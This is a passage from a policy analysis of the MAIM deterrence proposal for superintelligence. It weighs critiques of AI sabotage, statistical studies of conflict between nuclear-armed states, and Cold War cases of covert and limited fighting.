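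Wildeford and Delaney also raise a political obstacle. Governments treat training an AI model as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms change when the strategic situation does, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. The norm has already weakened somewhat. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, in what The Intercept (2026) called the first deliberate attack on private-sector data centres. But Iran was already at war and has no nuclear weapons, so the case is weak evidence about peacetime attacks between nuclear powers.

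Even a believable threat of sabotage may not deter a state from continuing its AI programme. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by stopping the programme as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope that the attack fails. Mazarr adds that a state may be able to prevent an attack if it reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes, which gives it a reason to hurry.

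Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A state that expects sabotage has to spend resources on protection, which slows it down. If its rivals aim their threats specifically at an intelligence recursion, it can also switch to a less dangerous way of developing AI. This is a good reply to the RAND objection so long as the state can give up recursion and keep the rest of its AI industry. If it thinks its rivals will attack whatever it does, it gains nothing by giving anything up.

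### How much time sabotage would buy

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would do lasting damage. The victim could rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere, and over time it might spread the work across many sites or protect it underground.

MIRI gives more technical reasons. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference before training finished. They could then go back to a saved version from before the sabotage and lose only the work done since. Damaging hardware on a large scale is also difficult, because different companies use different kinds of equipment and can turn off the power once they notice an attack. Even Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

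A short delay may still be valuable if the two sides are close. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. If that gap persisted, delaying American projects by six months would erase the American lead, unless American retaliation delayed China by as much. For a state with no serious AI programme, the same delay would only postpone the problem.

Sabotage that only delays a rival also has to be repeated. In the worked example, a prize of 1,000 justified any risk of major war below 4.8%. Suppose that a successful operation removes only a quarter of the danger because the rival recovers. The prize is then 250, and the tolerable risk falls to about 1%. Four operations with a 1% risk each add up to a 3.9% chance of war. A government could accept each operation without ever deciding to accept the total risk.

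A rival might do better to steal a model than to damage it. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, given the security of AI companies at the time. One defender of MAIM, commenting on their essay, counted such theft as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. If theft is easy, a state close behind the leader has less reason to attack anything. But a stolen model is less useful to a state that lacks the chips to run it widely or to train its successor.

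MIRI draws a more worrying conclusion from the limits of sabotage. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces an opponent that its plan will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that retaliation would outweigh the benefits of success. MAIM is meant to work mainly by denial. If sabotage only delays a project that might bring world dominance, denial will not deter a highly motivated state, and the attacker will have to threaten punishment instead. It would then have to threaten targets outside the AI project, near the top of the escalation ladder, where the risk of major war is greatest.

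### Knowing when to attack

Unlike a nuclear launch, which is a distinct event, progress in AI is gradual, and Wildeford and Delaney argue that no particular step would clearly justify an attack. A state could move towards superintelligence in small steps, none alarming enough to provoke a response.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully autonomous AI research is a clear enough line. They add that deterrence often works without precise lines, just as courts enforce laws that require "reasonable" behaviour. Governments can also explain over time which projects worry them most.

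MIRI objects that drawing the line at autonomous research would be too late, because once AI systems can do research by themselves, the step from acceptable work to a decisive advantage might be very short. An earlier line is also hard to draw, because developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. A model that gets better at programming probably gets better at AI research too, and it may improve further after its main training has finished. MIRI would rather have governments restrict chip factories or large concentrations of chips. Outsiders can see these, so violations would be much easier to detect, but the restrictions would delay useful AI as well as dangerous AI.

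How much time a state would have to respond is also disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence. David Abecassis, another critic they answer, thinks it might take days or weeks. Covert sabotage needs preparation, so a state would have to get ready before the recursion began if the faster timetable were right, and perhaps attack before it was sure.

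Even if both sides agreed on a line, each would still have to see whether the other had crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold describes this problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Governments can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost far less to develop than leading American ones. A government might also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a rival is racing to superintelligence when it is only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service.

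Such mistakes would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival has started a recursion in 5% of the periods that analysts check. The analysts detect 90% of real cases and raise a false alarm in 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 checks, they would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two thirds of the alarms would be wrong. These numbers are invented, but when the dangerous project is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases even if the false-alarm rate is low.

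Arnold worries most about what each side expects the other to do. A government may attack first because it fears that its rival thinks a breakthrough is near and will attack. Mazarr quotes the earlier RAND critique's warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Spying could add to the fear, since the victim cannot easily tell whether the spies want to monitor its work or steal it.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence makes conflict more likely, but reply that the problem comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They recommend inspections and better communication, which should reduce it. That is a fair defence of their advice, but it doesn't make sabotage safer in the meantime. MIRI also considers the argument for MAIM circular, because a state is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections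 it does not know when to carry out the threat.

### When AI threatens the nuclear balance itself

Cold War strategists could treat the nuclear balance as separate from whatever a smaller conflict was about. A war over Berlin, for example, would not have determined whether Soviet missiles could survive an American attack. In a war over AI, the two might be linked. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. If so, the rival's AI project threatens the second-strike capability that, according to the theory, makes sabotage safe.

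The danger could be smaller than that. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a full "strategic monopoly" from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state uses AI to gain a large conventional, economic or cyber advantage while its rival's nuclear weapons still work. Delaney thinks that even superintelligence would struggle to disarm a major nuclear power. A government can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks, and a physical attack on the weapons would probably miss some. Dozens of surviving warheads would be enough to destroy many cities.

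This doubt affects the decision to attack. If AI cannot overcome nuclear deterrence, the fear of nuclear war still restrains both sides, but the attacker has less to gain because its survival is not at stake. If AI can overcome deterrence, the attacker has far more to gain but much less reason to trust that any conflict will stay limited.

Suppose a government considers being disarmed and dominated as bad as a major nuclear war, a loss of 10,000 in the worked example. The gain from stopping the rival's project then depends on how likely the government thinks it is to be disarmed and dominated.

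| Estimated chance that the project would disarm the attacker | Gain from stopping it (*G*) | Highest tolerable risk of major war (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 24.8% |

If the government raises its estimate from 1% to 10%, it will accept sixteen times as much risk of war. Nobody can estimate the chance that precisely, because it depends on what a system that does not yet exist could do. Two advisers who have read the same intelligence reports may therefore disagree, with one estimating 1% and the other 10%.

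At the higher estimates, the stability-instability paradox is no longer the reason to attack. A government willing to accept a 24.8% chance of nuclear war is considering a preventive attack despite the danger, not because it believes an escalation ceiling will protect it. Nuclear weapons would still restrain it somewhat. With a prize of 1,000, two rivals without nuclear weapons, who would each lose 500 in a major war, would find sabotage worthwhile at any risk of war below 96%.

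A larger prize also changes the victim's behaviour. Suppose the victim values its project so highly that it retaliates 90% of the time, and that its retaliation leads to major war in 6% of cases. The overall risk of major war is then 5.4%. The attacker also expects to lose more from the retaliation itself, which raises *C* from 20 to 32. Even with a prize of 1,000, sabotage now has a net result of −72. Sabotage could therefore be less attractive when both sides care about superintelligence, if the attacker correctly predicts how strongly the victim will respond.

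Timing partly resolves the problem. A state would want to sabotage a rival's project before it produced anything capable of disarming the other side. Until then, both nuclear forces still work, so the first premise of the argument holds. The paradox fits AI best in this period, because the attacker can fear what the project may produce while relying on the current nuclear balance.

A state that attacks a rival's AI project early has less evidence that the project is dangerous. The project's capabilities may be unclear, and another year of spying might show that it was harmless. If the state waits for better evidence, it may find that the rival has already learned to interfere with its warning systems or track some of its submarines, and it might not know how many. A state that no longer trusts its second-strike capability can again face the Cold War incentive to use its nuclear weapons before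 losing them.

A failed early attack can also lead to a larger war. Limits on a conflict hold only while both sides prefer them to further escalation. A government that thinks it will be defenceless in a year may see little point in stopping after one failed attack, even though its nuclear weapons still work today. The victim can respond by offering inspections or slowing the project. If it does neither, the attacker's fear grows as the project advances.

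### How likely leaders are to attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered three scenarios in which a race to AGI might lead to preventive war. They judged the probability of war low in absolute terms, but thought a state was more likely to attack to keep its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same conclusions.

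Their framework has four variables, which the newsletter Import AI quotes from the later version:

- **The expected shift in power.** A large and rapid change that leaves a state vulnerable gives it more reason to attack.
- **The effectiveness of an attack.** Leaders need to think that force would actually prevent the shift.
- **The cost of an attack.** This includes retaliation and the risk of a larger war, so the nuclear balance matters most here.
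- **The expected inevitability of conflict.** A state has less to lose by fighting now if it expects its rival to attack or make excessive demands later.

They think a preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect the change to be rapid and whoever gets AGI first to keep the advantage. These beliefs may be wrong. Import AI points out that people who advise governments might make an attack more likely by explaining how powerful AGI could be.

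The finding about monopolies implies that the leading state might also attack. A state that already had AGI would know from experience what the technology could do, and could use it to plan an attack on a rival that was catching up. That rival's nuclear weapons might still deter a full-scale war but not sabotage. MAIM's supporters have concentrated on the opposite case, in which the lagging state attacks the leader.

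Delaney gives probabilities for that case, with the United States ahead and China deciding whether to attack. He puts about 70% on China expecting near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If both happen, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25% for the whole sequence.

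The first two figures alone imply a 42% chance of serious Chinese sabotage. That is compatible with Burdette and Demelash's low probability of war, because Delaney's figures cover a range of attacks that starts with hacking. The stability-instability paradox would predict frequent sabotage with little risk of war. But Delaney's figures are personal judgements, and Burdette and Demelash reasoned from scenarios, so neither study measured anything.

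American policy analysts have also begun to discuss preventive action. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, published by CNAS in August 2026, considers four situations: both the United States and China are pursuing AGI, one is about to develop it, only one has it, or both do. Stokes recommends that the US government use a scenario exercise to work out in what circumstances and how it might act against a Chinese AGI project. He also recommends diplomatic channels with China, and preparations to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

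His general argument gives governments reasons to be cautious about attacking. AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a state would have to turn it into useful and affordable applications and might fail. The emergence of AGI may also be too gradual or too hidden for anyone to tell which of the four situations applies. A government that accepted both points would see less to gain from a preventive strike and find it harder to time one.

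Press coverage emphasized military action much more than the report's summary did. The blogger ludditus, in *Look who wants to start another war!*, reproduces part of a South China Morning Post article headlined "US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first". According to the newspaper, Stokes told an online event that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should work out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. The summary's recommendations mention the scenario exercise but not strikes, though the newspaper reported that Stokes raised preventive strikes in the full text as something for the government to consider. Considering an attack in an exercise is very different from planning one, but the headline might still worry Chinese officials.

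### Restraint and resilience as alternatives to MAIM

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, with no single moment when one country is about to win. He also expects it to be much more useful in some fields than in others. New scientific ideas would still need testing, and factories would still have to make the products. A rival would have time to respond without bombing anything. Mazarr adds that American and Chinese officials do not so far seem to expect a sudden transition, though he accepts that they could become dangerous if they did.

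He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Since neither would fully trust the promise, each would also watch the other's projects, keep its AI competitive, and protect its society against AI-enabled attacks and accidents. To protect its AI industry, each would hide, disperse, and defend equipment and keep spare capacity.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience. The strategy draws on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers. It is meant to deter conflict over AI without holding back American technology.

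In the worked example, resilience lowers the chance that sabotage succeeds. If that chance falls from 50% to 10%, a prize of 1,000 justifies a risk of war of only 0.8% instead of 4.8%. Resilience therefore makes sabotage less attractive without a threat of nuclear retaliation. It also helps when the attacker misjudges the victim's resolve, because the attacker can see there is little to gain even if the victim does nothing.

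The transition could be dangerous, however, because a government that expects its rival's data centres to become much harder to damage next year has a reason to attack them now. If a state fortified its data centres heavily and refused to negotiate or allow inspections, Hendrycks and Khoja would treat this as confirmation of hostile intentions.

The comparison with nuclear forces also has a limit. McNamara could welcome better-protected Soviet missiles because they made a Soviet first strike less likely. Protecting an AI project may reassure its owner in the same way, but the project keeps advancing, and if the rival fears what the finished system will do, protecting it makes that fear worse. Resilience would work best if, as Mazarr expects, AI advances gradually enough that neither side ever thinks it is about to lose everything.

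## Statistical studies of conflict between nuclear-armed states

If the stability-instability paradox is right, two nuclear-armed rivals should have more small conflicts than they would without nuclear weapons. Political scientists have tested this using records of international disputes. They disagree about whether it is true, partly because few states have nuclear weapons and partly because nobody can observe how the same rivals would have behaved without them.

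### How researchers count conflicts

Most of these studies record whether a pair of states, called a dyad, had a dispute in each year and how serious it was. One pair in one year is a dyad-year. The records usually come from the Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset, which covers threats to use force, displays of force, uses of force and wars, and groups battle deaths into ranges, the highest being "1,000 or more". Researchers then check whether disputes are more common when both states have nuclear weapons, after allowing for other influences such as distance, trade and military strength.

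In *No paradox here?*, Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) compiled 566,221 dyad-years (one pair of states in one year) from 1954 to 2010. Of these, 99.5% had no dispute. Bailo and Goldsmith scored the rest on a scale that runs up to 6 and combines hostility with deaths.

| Who has nuclear weapons | Pairs | Dyad-years | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
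| One state | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both states | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

Pairs of nuclear-armed states average much more conflict than other pairs, but nuclear weapons may not be the cause, because states with dangerous enemies have more reason to build them. Most of the non-nuclear pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, have nothing to fight about. The nuclear pairs also vary widely. Twenty-five of the 44, including Britain and France, had no conflict, while India and Pakistan averaged 3.54. The next highest average was 1.09, for the United States and China.

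### Why one study found war 2.7 million times less likely

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, reported the pattern the paradox predicts. When both states had nuclear weapons, the odds of war fell steeply, but the states took more risks in less intense disputes. When only one state had them, both disputes and wars were more likely.

The estimated fall in the odds of war was implausibly large. According to Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, the earlier work implied that nuclear pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. Bell and Miller (2013), in *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation shows the critical necessity of reviewing*, had already traced the exaggeration to a computational error. The source of the trouble is visible in Rauchhaus's data, which Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation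 and Rare Events*, sets out as a simple count of dyad-years:

| | War | No war |
|---|---|---|
| Both states have nuclear weapons | 0 | 805 |
| All other pairs | 62 | 454,752 |

The usual method for data like these is logistic regression. In its simplest form, it estimates

log odds of war = *α* + *β* × (1 if both states have nuclear weapons, otherwise 0)

and looks for the values of *α* and *β* that fit the data best. Here no nuclear pair ever went to war, so a more negative *β* always fits slightly better and there is no best value. Statisticians call this problem separation. A computer program may still stop somewhere and report a number, but that number has little to do with history. A ratio of 2.7 million corresponds to a *β* of about −14.8. A *β* of −15.8 would fit practically as well and would give a ratio of 7.3 million.

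The counts are weak evidence. The other pairs went to war in about one dyad-year out of 7,300. At that rate, the nuclear pairs' 805 dyad-years would produce an average of 0.11 wars, so there was about a 90% chance of seeing none even if nuclear weapons made no difference. A single war would have made the nuclear pairs' rate about nine times that of the others. The Kargil war of 1999 could be counted as one, since Bailo and Goldsmith accept that it passed the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths.

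This comparison is somewhat biased against nuclear deterrence, because most of the other pairs are states with no quarrel. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided war through decades of crises, which is more surprising than peace between Tanzania and Turkey. But measuring the effect of deterrence requires a good estimate of how often such bitter rivals would have fought without nuclear weapons, and the table does not provide one.

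Correcting for separation can make nuclear pairs look more likely to fight than other pairs, even though none of them ever did. Beiser-McGrath shows that in this simple case the most common correction amounts to adding half an observation to each cell. Nuclear pairs then have 0.5 wars in 806 dyad-years, a rate of 0.06%, compared with 0.014% for the others, so they appear more than four times as likely to fight. Rainey (2016), in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models*, also warns that this correction often produces narrower ranges of uncertainty than even very sceptical starting assumptions would. The war data are too sparse for any method to give a reliable estimate.

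### Bell and Miller's results and Suh's re-examination

Small disputes are more common than wars, so they offer a better test. Using data from 1945 to 2000 and allowing for earlier conflict between the same two states, Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, nor significantly more or less belligerent in small disputes. This removes the statistical support that Rauchhaus had seemed to provide for the paradox. But there are so few nuclear pairs that even a fairly large effect could fail to reach significance, so the result does not prove that nuclear weapons have no effect.

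Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, but not more war, when only one of the two states had nuclear weapons. They thought this was because states expand their interests after acquiring nuclear weapons. They found less evidence that states use these weapons as a shield to attack opponents with stronger conventional forces.

Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, argues that even this result depends on questionable choices. Bell and Miller analysed every pair of states together, as if the pairs were basically alike. But the United States, for instance, has both nuclear weapons and interests all over the world, and such an analysis may attribute disputes to its weapons when its interests caused them. When Suh used methods that allow for differences between pairs, the evidence that nuclear weapons make states more aggressive was no longer robust. Instead, nuclear-armed states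 were less likely to be the targets of disputes.

Suh (2022), in *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons*, a summary for general readers, reports that this deterrent effect holds whether or not the opponent has nuclear weapons. The paradox predicts the opposite for two nuclear-armed states. Suh suggests that a nuclear threat may be easier to believe when a state is defending its own territory than when it is trying to seize another's. By that reasoning, a threat made to protect a data centre on the victim's own soil would be easier to believe, at least as a response to an open attack.

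### Synthetic control: a non-nuclear double for a real rivalry

Bailo and Goldsmith think the earlier studies used the wrong comparison. A regression on all pairs gives Botswana and Costa Rica the same weight as India and Pakistan. The right comparison for nuclear-armed India and Pakistan would be India and Pakistan without nuclear weapons, but no such pair exists after 1990, when Bailo and Goldsmith consider that Pakistan became a nuclear state. They therefore built an approximation with a method called synthetic control, which works like this:

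1. Choose two rivals and the year in which the second of them acquired nuclear weapons.
2. Average their conflict score over five years at a time, to smooth out single incidents.
3. Collect between 17 and 27 other pairs with a similar amount of conflict before that year. Leave out any pair in which both states have nuclear weapons, and any that includes one of the two rivals.
4. Have a computer find the weighted mixture of these pairs that best matches the real rivals before the chosen year. It uses past conflict and 21 other characteristics, such as distance, trade, alliances and the military balance.
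5. Follow the same mixture after that year. The gap between the real rivals and the mixture is the estimated effect of nuclear weapons.

The double for India and Pakistan was a weighted average of four other pairs: Egypt–Israel (56.5%), Greece–Turkey (32.4%), Nicaragua–Costa Rica (10.6%) and Chile–Argentina (0.5%). If those pairs had conflict scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 in some year, the double's score would be 0.565 × 2 + 0.324 × 1, or about 1.45.

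Only three rivalries had enough data from before both sides were nuclear-armed.

| Rivals | Both nuclear-armed from | Largest parts of the double | Conflict afterwards, compared with the double |
|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 1990 | Egypt–Israel, Greece–Turkey | Clearly higher |
| China–India | 1988 | Nicaragua–Costa Rica, Greece–Turkey | About the same, and close to zero |
| North Korea–United States | 2006 | Israel–Saudi Arabia, Greece–Turkey | Lower |

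Bailo and Goldsmith found that only India and Pakistan fit the paradox. They also tested a narrower version, based on Powell's work, in which nuclear weapons encourage conflict when the weaker state is more resolved. They judged that Pakistan was the weaker but more resolved state in its dispute with India over Kashmir, as was North Korea in its dispute with the United States, but conflict rose only between India and Pakistan. China and India both cared little about their disputed border, so the narrower version predicted no increase in conflict there.

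For the other major rivalries, Bailo and Goldsmith could only look at how conflict changed over time. US conflict with the Soviet Union and with China did not clearly jump when those countries acquired nuclear weapons. Conflict between China and the Soviet Union rose after China's first nuclear test in 1964 but subsided after about two decades.

The India–Pakistan result is weaker than it looks. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979, so a comparison case built mostly from that pair would probably have stayed calm after 1990 anyway. The scoring also exaggerates the later conflict. Every war with at least 1,000 deaths gets the same fatality score, so the much bloodier war of 1971 scores no higher on fatalities than Kargil. The five-year average around 1971 is lower than the one around Kargil because quiet years preceded the 1971 war.

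The other two results have weaknesses too. The data end in 2010, which leaves only four years for North Korea and misses the serious tensions between China and India in 2017 and 2020. North Korea did not convincingly show that it could put a nuclear warhead on a missile until 2013. Before then it had nuclear weapons but hardly any second-strike capability against the United States, so the case is a poor test of a theory about mutual nuclear deterrence.

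### Comparing stable and unstable nuclear balances

Kroenig and Trager test the theory more directly by comparing pairs of nuclear-armed states. Their data cover 624 dyad-years from 1950 to 1992, with 46 disputes. They called the nuclear balance stable if each state could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland, which was true in 49% of the dyad-years. Disputes occurred in 10% of stable dyad-years and 4% of unstable ones.

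They then controlled for distance, trade, democracy and conventional strength. For a pair with average characteristics, moving from an unstable to a stable balance raised the estimated chance of a dispute in a given year from 0.05% to 0.5%, which they report as a 952% increase. The data support the direction of this effect much better than its size, since the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 0.4% for an unstable pair and from almost zero to 3.4% for a stable one.

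Cause and effect could also run the other way, because states that expect trouble may invest in more secure nuclear forces. Kroenig and Trager checked for this by removing the most obvious nuclear rivals (the United States and the Soviet Union, and India and Pakistan) from their analysis, and the relationship remained.

A harder problem is that a state able to reach its enemy may still be unable to retaliate after a first strike. Wohlstetter's vulnerable bombers would have passed the test of reach if they had the range. Some of the "unstable" pairs may also have been distant countries that had no quarrel and so no reason to build weapons that could reach each other. Two alternative measures partly address these objections. One also requires each side to have more than 25% of the pair's warheads, and the other rises with the number of warheads and types of delivery system on both sides. Both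 gave the same result, which makes this the best statistical evidence for the paradox. E-IR's *Ignore the Paradox*, a later essay that calls the evidence "very flimsy", does not discuss this result.

If Kroenig and Trager are right, a less stable nuclear balance may reduce conventional conflict. But it would be unwise to pursue peace this way without knowing how much more dangerous each remaining dispute would become. Suppose making the balance unstable cut the yearly chance of a dispute from 10% to 4%. The total risk of nuclear war would still rise if each dispute became more than 2.5 times as likely to turn nuclear. Kroenig and Trager would rather keep the nuclear balance stable and use conventional forces to deal with the smaller conflicts.

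The finding also suggests that governments might become more cautious about sabotage if AI made them less sure of their second-strike capability. But Kroenig and Trager measured how stable the balance was in each year, not whether a government feared that it would soon lose its deterrent. That fear could make a government less cautious.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have more experience of preventive attacks on nuclear programmes than on AI projects. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which nuclear facilities or materials were targets. Some attacks happened during ongoing wars, such as the Allied strikes on German facilities in the Second World War and the attacks on Iraqi facilities in 1991. Others came in peacetime, such as Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, which an article in Good Authority called a "bolt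 from the blue".

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied attacks on nuclear programs from 1941 to 2000, as well as cases in which a government seriously considered one. Violent conflict between the two states made an attack, or serious consideration of one, more likely. That estimate is nearly three times its standard error, and other researchers reproduced it in 2020 using the original data and code.

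Fuhrmann and Kreps found little evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held attackers back. Governments were more likely to attack when they believed that the other state might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways, and they would accept substantial harm to stop a nuclear programme that seriously threatened them.

The attacks on Iran in June 2025 fit this finding, although they came long after the data end. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites even though Iran had many missiles and could be expected to respond. Iran did respond, firing at Israeli cities and an American base in Qatar.

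Neither Iraq in 1981 nor Iran in 2025 had nuclear weapons. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* covers only attacks on states without them, so it cannot show how much protection a nuclear arsenal gives. It does show that the threat of conventional retaliation is often not enough to deter a frightened government.

A government that wants to stop a nuclear programme can avoid nuclear retaliation from the target by attacking before the programme produces a weapon. Attacking an American or Chinese AI project early would not avoid that risk, because both countries already have nuclear weapons.

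### Few nuclear states and uncounted covert action

Only about ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, so the same countries appear in many of the pairs that all these studies analyse. Events in Moscow can worsen Soviet relations with Washington, London and Beijing at once, and treating these as three independent observations understates the uncertainty. *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* reanalysed about six years of articles in a leading journal and found that correcting for this overlap roughly doubled standard errors, on average. Most of the findings still held, but few of them depended on as small a group of countries as the nuclear studies do.

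The data also miss most of the period in which governments have been able to damage each other through computer networks. Kroenig and Trager's data end in 1992, Bell and Miller's in 2000, and Bailo and Goldsmith's in 2010.

These studies mostly miss covert sabotage, even in the years they cover. The disputes dataset records open military acts by one government against another. A hacked control system, a bribed engineer or an unexplained fire would rarely qualify, and Stuxnet did its damage without any visible use of armed force. Researchers have had to count some kinds of covert action separately. A dataset described by Georgia Tech covers cases in which governments captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to stop an adversary from getting weapons of mass destruction. At least four countries have done this, against nine national programmes.

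Recording conflict by pairs of countries can also hide the deaths in a well-known attack. In 2010 a torpedo almost certainly fired by North Korea sank the South Korean warship Cheonan during joint exercises with the United States, killing 46 sailors. Because the dead were South Korean, the record for North Korea and the United States lists the incident only as a use of force without fatalities.

The missing cases matter most if nuclear weapons lead states to replace open attacks with hidden ones. Suppose two rivals have 10 open clashes and 5 covert operations in the decade before both get nuclear weapons, and 6 open clashes and 15 covert operations in the decade after. Anyone counting only the open clashes would report a 40% fall in conflict, although the total had risen by 40%. Such a shift is compatible with both Bell and Miller's finding of no difference in small disputes and Suh's finding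 that nuclear states are targets less often. But the missing cases also prevent anyone from showing that the shift took place. Researchers would have to study individual cases, preferably ones old enough for governments to have opened their archives.

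## Cold War cases of hidden and limited fighting

Archives and memoirs show how leaders handled four Cold War episodes that involved, or nearly involved, secret combat, sabotage or limited strikes. Both sides had a secure second-strike capability only in the last case, the American sabotage of Soviet technology in the 1980s, so the three earlier cases cannot directly confirm the stability-instability paradox. They do show what governments did when they feared a small fight would grow.

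### Soviet pilots over Korea, 1950–53

On 1 November 1950, swept-wing jets surprised United Nations pilots near the Yalu River, which separates North Korea from China. Russians flew the jets, according to a history of the air war reviewed in The Washington Times (2003). *The Russians in MiG Alley*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how their MiG-15 fighters flew from Chinese airfields in Manchuria in regiments of 35 to 40 aircraft. Soviet units fought there until the war ended in July 1953. They flew 75% of the fighter missions in support of North Korea, according to an article on Korean War Educator.

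Both sides limited this fight. Moscow put its pilots in Chinese uniforms and kept them away from the front line, where the Americans might have captured them. Washington officially left the Manchurian airfields alone, although they were the obvious target. By March 1951 American eavesdroppers had heard pilots and ground controllers speaking Russian, but the US government did not tell the public. As late as 1983 the US Air Force's official history suggested that the pilots were Chinese.

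A review in Lawfare points out that American secrecy is more puzzling than Soviet secrecy, because Washington could have embarrassed an enemy by exposing its involvement. The political scientist Austin Carson explains American secrecy as "tacit collusion". His *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) argues that rivals hide foreign involvement in a war when they fear unintended escalation. Secrecy gives them a "backstage" where they can break the limits on a war without creating public pressure to go further. Paul Nitze, a senior State Department official at the time, gave the same reason. He said the public would have demanded retaliation if the government had disclosed the facts, "and we did not want war with the Soviets."

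ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, which discusses Carson's book, notes that a rival government can also read secrecy as a sign that an intervention will stay limited. This works only if the rival knows about the intervention, and Carson thinks it usually does.

The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb only in 1949. It still had far fewer atomic weapons than the United States, and its bombers could barely reach American territory. Mutual nuclear deterrence did not yet exist, so it cannot explain why Moscow felt able to send its pilots.

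American behaviour resembles the shield mechanism only a little. The victim did hold back for fear of a larger war, but Nitze spoke of war with the Soviets, not of nuclear war, and Soviet armies in Europe were reason enough for fear even without atomic bombs. The low-risk mechanism fits worse, because officials who thought escalation practically impossible would have had no reason to hide the fighting from their own voters.

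Carson's explanation does not depend on the nuclear balance, and governments behaved similarly once both superpowers had secure nuclear forces. In the 1980s the United States sent weapons through Pakistan to Afghan rebels fighting Soviet troops. American officials worried that open evidence of this might provoke a Soviet attack on Pakistan, according to War on the Rocks (2019). In 1985 President Reagan approved more sophisticated weapons and set out to force a Soviet withdrawal, but his administration still concealed some of what it was doing.

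Secrecy helped keep the Korean air war from spreading, but it also made the fighting easier to continue for almost three years. If rivals can fight out of public view without much pressure to escalate, they may do so more often. Covert sabotage of an AI project, unlike a missile strike, could stay out of public view in the same way.

### American plans against China's nuclear programme, 1963–64

President Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable". According to one of his officials, he wondered aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy China's few nuclear facilities. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to show that his administration did much more than talk about the problem.

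In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to coerce China, ranging from diplomacy and sabotage to a blockade, conventional air strikes and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, called open military force "unrealistic" and warned of retaliation and escalation if the United States acted alone. The chiefs thought Soviet cooperation might determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly gave in.

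Kennedy sought that cooperation in July, when his envoy Averell Harriman asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether the Soviet Union would act to limit China's nuclear programme or accept American action to do so. Khrushchev showed no interest and said that nuclear weapons would make China "more restrained".

The administration also considered covert action. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed commando raids. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as the suspected reactor site at Baotou without being shot down. After the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba, he wanted plans based on better intelligence. The Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing in December, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

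After Kennedy's death, the State Department analyst Robert Johnson compared the options in a detailed study of April 1964. He found that bombers would need too many flights to destroy the targets. A team of 100 saboteurs from Taiwan could badly damage a site but not destroy it. The United States might also have missed some facilities. Even a successful attack would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground. In the meantime, China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia. In earlier work Johnson had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China without suffering the same in return.

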